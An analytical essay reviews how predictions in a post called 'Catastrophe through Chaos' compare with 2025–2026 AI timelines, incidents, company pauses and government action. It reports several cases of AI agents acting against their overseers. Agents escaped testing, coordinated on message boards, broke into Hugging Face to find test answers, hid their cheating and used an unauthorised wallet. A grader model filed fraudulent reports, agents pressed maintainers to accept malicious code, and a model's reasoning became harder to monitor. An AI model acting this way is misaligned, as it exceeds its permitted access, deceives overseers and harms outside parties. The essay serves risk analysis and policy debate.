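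The assessment still changed the views of the forecasters whose dates Hobbhahn had broadly followed. In September Kokotajlo told the US Senate that there was about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project brought their forecast forward and now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which would be ahead of Hobbhahn's 2028 line.

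Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the METR assessment was their biggest single source, so their forecast and METR's estimate are not independent evidence for 2027.

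Hobbhahn's fast case now looks unlikely. No AI replaced a top researcher by the end of 2025. In autumn 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found substantial progress on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Replacing one researcher is easier than replacing all of them, but the model's weakness in choosing goals is evidence against its being able to do even that.

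### Three undated claims

Hobbhahn also assumed that developers would extend the gains from checkable tasks, such as programming, to work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. In a year, however, models had improved at evaluation design from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These results do not show whether training on checkable tasks caused the improvement.

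The claim that there will be no overnight jump from TAI to ASI remains untested because that transition has not happened. A doubling of the pace of research at Anthropic is a large acceleration, but far from an overnight jump. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software alone can drive the process. That is within Hobbhahn's range of six months to three years.

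It is unclear whether at least three developers are within six months of each other. OpenAI and Google appear close in Naam's data, with horizons of 12 and 9 minutes. That is a difference of less than half a doubling, or under three months at one doubling every six months, although the two companies' tasks may differ in difficulty. Anthropic is harder to place. Naam considers the possibility that it is far ahead, and complains that it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the METR assessment to protect information that could speed up other developers. This suggests that it has methods its rivals lack, whereas Hobbhahn expected such details to leak fairly quickly. If AI-driven research makes the leader even faster, the gap could widen before TAI arrives.

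### The commenters' forecasts

One reader of *Catastrophe through Chaos* rejected the whole list. The reader said they would be "shocked" if an AI produced a medium-quality conference paper in 2025, and predicted that general-purpose AI would not do high-quality new research in 2026, though specialised systems like the protein-folding program AlphaFold probably would. The Zochi paper counts against the first forecast, and the results in mathematics count against the second. But the evidence supports the reader's complaint that AI could not reliably do machine learning tasks of about 30 minutes in actual use. The best 80% horizon was still 25 minutes in August 2025, and Naam's figures suggest that the complaint was still partly valid in late 2026.

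A second commenter gave the post's timeline a 35–40% chance of being correct and expected world-changing AI in the 2030s or 2040s. No single outcome can prove such a probability wrong, and the timeline's most important predictions are not yet due. But 2025 and 2026 went roughly as Hobbhahn expected or faster, which should have raised the estimate. One of this commenter's reasons was that cheap competition, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, might destroy the industry's profits. That risk had not put off investors by November 2026, when Newsroom America mentioned Anthropic's recent "blockbuster" stock market flotation.

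A third reader, who otherwise agreed with the post, expected AI to get better at research slightly sooner than Hobbhahn did. That expectation has been the most accurate of the three so far.

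## Accidents, companies and governments against the record

Most of the predictions in *Catastrophe through Chaos* about accidents, companies, governments and the public have no dates. Hobbhahn sets them in the years around transformative AI, so events in 2026 can support or weaken them but rarely settle them. Some are also worded so loosely that almost nothing could contradict them.

| Expectation | Could a definite event refute it? | Verdict |
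|---|---|---|
| Agents regularly cause small accidents and evade guardrails | Yes | Matched, mostly in testing |
| Even severe loss of life does not stop deployment | Yes | Untested |
| No company pauses voluntarily | Yes, if "pause" has a minimum length | Contradicted by short pauses, untested for long ones |
| Developers' security is inadequate | Yes | Matched at OpenAI |
| Developers' goodwill declines | Hardly, since nobody measures goodwill | Mixed |
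| The US passes no major law on frontier AI safety | Yes, apart from the word "major" | Matched up to September 2026 |
| Governments lack the will for drastic action | Partly | Mixed |
| The military and the companies are each half in control | Hardly | Mixed |
| The West mostly rallies behind Washington | Partly | Unclear |
| People dislike AI, but few vote on it | Yes | Low priority matched, on thin evidence |

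### The accidents of 2026

The largest accident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, pooled their work on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

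METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He also testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

OpenAI had missed early signs. One of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 21 July the company publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

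In another case, outsiders forced OpenAI to disclose an incident. In May, OpenAI agents turned a dormant German wiki for software developers into a message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already reported, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another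 incident*).

OpenAI then began to publish cases more systematically. It released six reports on 16 September, and by mid-October it had listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

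Other developers had accidents too. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, and later counted four. All happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had left the internet connected by mistake. Meta disclosed a similar accident in August, according to Rep. Lieu's office (2026).

Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for safety, lost control of its agents. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and invented online identities to press the maintainers of a software project to accept malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.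 Anthropic dates the public report to 4 August. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

These cases closely match Hobbhahn's picture of agents that break rules to complete a task and then hide it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list shows that such behaviour recurs, but not how often, because it leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong.

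The scenario matches the record less well on where accidents happen. Hobbhahn mainly describes agents that people are already using, whereas the worst cases of 2026 came from training and testing, when developers knew least about their most capable systems and had often turned safeguards down. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This fits Hobbhahn's expectation that guardrails on released products will seem good enough.

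### Would deaths change anything?

The reader who raised warning shots under Hobbhahn's post argued that a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would be enough to alarm the public, but that a chatbot driving one unstable person to violence would not. The press had already linked at least two suicides to chatbots, and the public had hardly reacted. The reader compared the possible response to a larger disaster with the response to nuclear accidents. French voters have accepted nuclear power despite its accidents, while German and Italian voters have not. The reader thought the public would probably be at least as frightened as it was after Chernobyl, but admitted that this was hard to predict.

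Hobbhahn answered that even severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits. The incidents above don't settle the disagreement, because they involved stolen credentials, data and money rather than deaths. The nuclear comparison also suggests that each side could be right about different countries. Restraint in some countries would offer little reassurance if those with the leading developers carried on.

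The incidents do show how companies respond to a smaller shock. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and Hobbhahn used the same phrase before the Senate. According to Irwin, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the break-in, felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissed the alarm as "another Covid hoax".

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company in a race thus gave up both time and computing power for these measures.

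On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The accident therefore did not stop OpenAI from releasing a more capable model that was also harder to monitor.

It is unclear how much of the delay the accident caused. OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra might pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Eight days later it described them as a response to both the incident and Astra's abilities. So far the record supports Hobbhahn's view on accidents without deaths, where there was least disagreement to begin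 with.

### Pauses, pledges and the race

Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. Taken literally, that was wrong by the summer of 2026. Besides OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped work on most new product features.

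But Hobbhahn was probably thinking of a pause long enough for a company to lose its place in the race. Both developers stopped parts of their work for weeks and then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that "neither is stopping". It remains untested whether any company would hold back for six months while its rivals continued.

The evidence on goodwill is even more mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, as Firstpost reported, but it did pause some training that summer. In August, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), though this is an AI-generated summary. The same month, OpenAI delayed Astra and told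 the White House without being required to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A reader could call this declining goodwill or growing responsibility, since Hobbhahn gives no measure of either. A more precise claim would be that companies give up binding promises and keep the freedom to decide case by case. Anthropic's conduct fits that claim well. The loss of binding promises matters because a company can abandon a voluntary pause as soon as a rival gets too close.

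Anthropic says a company can slow down alone, but slowing the whole industry needs coordination with governments and a way to check that everyone complies. It wants such a mechanism "as soon as possible". In September OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. These statements support Hobbhahn's view that the leaders understand their incentives, but he did not predict that they would publicly ask for help changing those incentives.

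The extent of the companies' commitment is less certain. Axios reported that all the frontier companies had jointly signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". Anthropic says only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed, and their signatures do not bind the company.

Hobbhahn was right about security, at least at OpenAI, where agents gained administrator access in a research cluster before anyone stopped them. Anthropic's security was not at fault in its own July incidents, but the company says it concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and moved the engineers for that reason.

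### Laws and emergency orders

Congress behaved much as Hobbhahn expected. After the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Other lawmakers worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and twenty representatives signed a letter asking for open hearings. Irwin reported on 4 September that none of the recent bills was advancing. The House had six session weeks left in the year and the Senate about eight, and members were busy with the budget, a war with Iran and the midterm elections.

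A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, though Irwin had also doubted that any committee would hold one soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that existing laws on negligence and product liability might apply. But he said criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

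The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Courts may therefore set rules before Congress does, a possibility Hobbhahn's post leaves out.

His claim that regulation would depend on developers' good intentions has held up well for accidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI's list of incidents is voluntary, and senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public.

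Hobbhahn's prediction about Europe is harder to test. He expected the European Union to have "some requirements here and there" that would be too diluted to meaningfully prevent a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models. But as long as no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether the law prevented one or was never needed.

The US executive branch provided the clearest evidence against the picture of passive government. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It was the first time a government's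 intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

An order that takes a leading product off the market for more than two weeks is drastic by most standards. Hobbhahn allowed for an exception, since he expected officials concerned with national security to treat AI as a strategic technology. But he also expected no one in government to have a plan, and the June episode does not show whether anyone did. The government showed it could stop a model quickly, but its order targeted foreigners' access and would not have stopped Anthropic from training a more dangerous model.

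### The military, China and the allies

Hobbhahn expected the armed forces and the AI companies to be long-standing partners, with each side "kinda half in control". In February 2026 the Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

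The quarrel contradicts the partnership but fits the confusion about who is in charge. It also counts against Hobbhahn's remark that the military has a fairly safety-oriented culture, although one could argue that operating safely is different from accepting limits on use. The phrase "half in control" predicts little, because it would fit both close cooperation and an open breach. His claim that the agencies have run internal exercises on a fast takeoff is specific enough to be true or false, but it is hard to check because such exercises would normally be secret.

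On China, Hobbhahn was right to expect that debates about AI safety would turn into debates about national security, as much of the September hearing did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slower development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. The Republican Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His question weakens one of the main excuses for racing, because if Beijing fears uncontrolled AI for its own reasons, some limits may suit both countries.

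Hobbhahn was barely forecasting when he described Western support for American chip controls, because the Dutch government had already restricted ASML's sales to China. The order of June 2026, however, covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. Britain and the Netherlands can support keeping chips from China and still object when Washington cuts off their citizens. If such orders become common, allies will have more reason to build or buy models that Washington cannot switch off.

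Britain does seem to have a special role. Its AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards less than a month after Washington lifted the order, which fits Hobbhahn's description of Britain as the one other country that prepared early. This access is weaker evidence about the rest of the West, on which his prediction mainly depends.

### What the public cares about

Hobbhahn expected the typical citizen to dislike AI without making it a core voting issue, at least in the beginning. Irwin's report from Washington supports the prediction about voting. Irwin wrote that while people in AI safety panicked over Hugging Face, the rest of America was "stuck on data centers", surveillance cameras and matters unrelated to AI. This is one journalist's impression two months before the midterms, and weaker evidence than a poll that asks voters to rank issues. Hobbhahn also thought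 that any political will would come mostly from lost jobs, but Irwin mentions data centres and not jobs.

A commenter under the post came closer, predicting soon after it appeared that the backlash would stay "at a really basic level" for at least about two more years, with complaints about AI art, AI's energy use and chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". The commenter argued that job losses would provoke no immediate reaction, because many employers would simply not replace people who retired. The two years end in early 2027. Anger about data centres fits the prediction about energy, though people may object to them for other reasons, such as noise or electricity bills. The bill to ban superintelligence is a much less basic response, but it came from politicians rather than a mass movement.

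Hobbhahn also wrote that only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military could influence the course of AI. The German wiki is a small counterexample. A few outside researchers pieced together deleted pages from the site's edit history, and within a day of their report OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such incidents.
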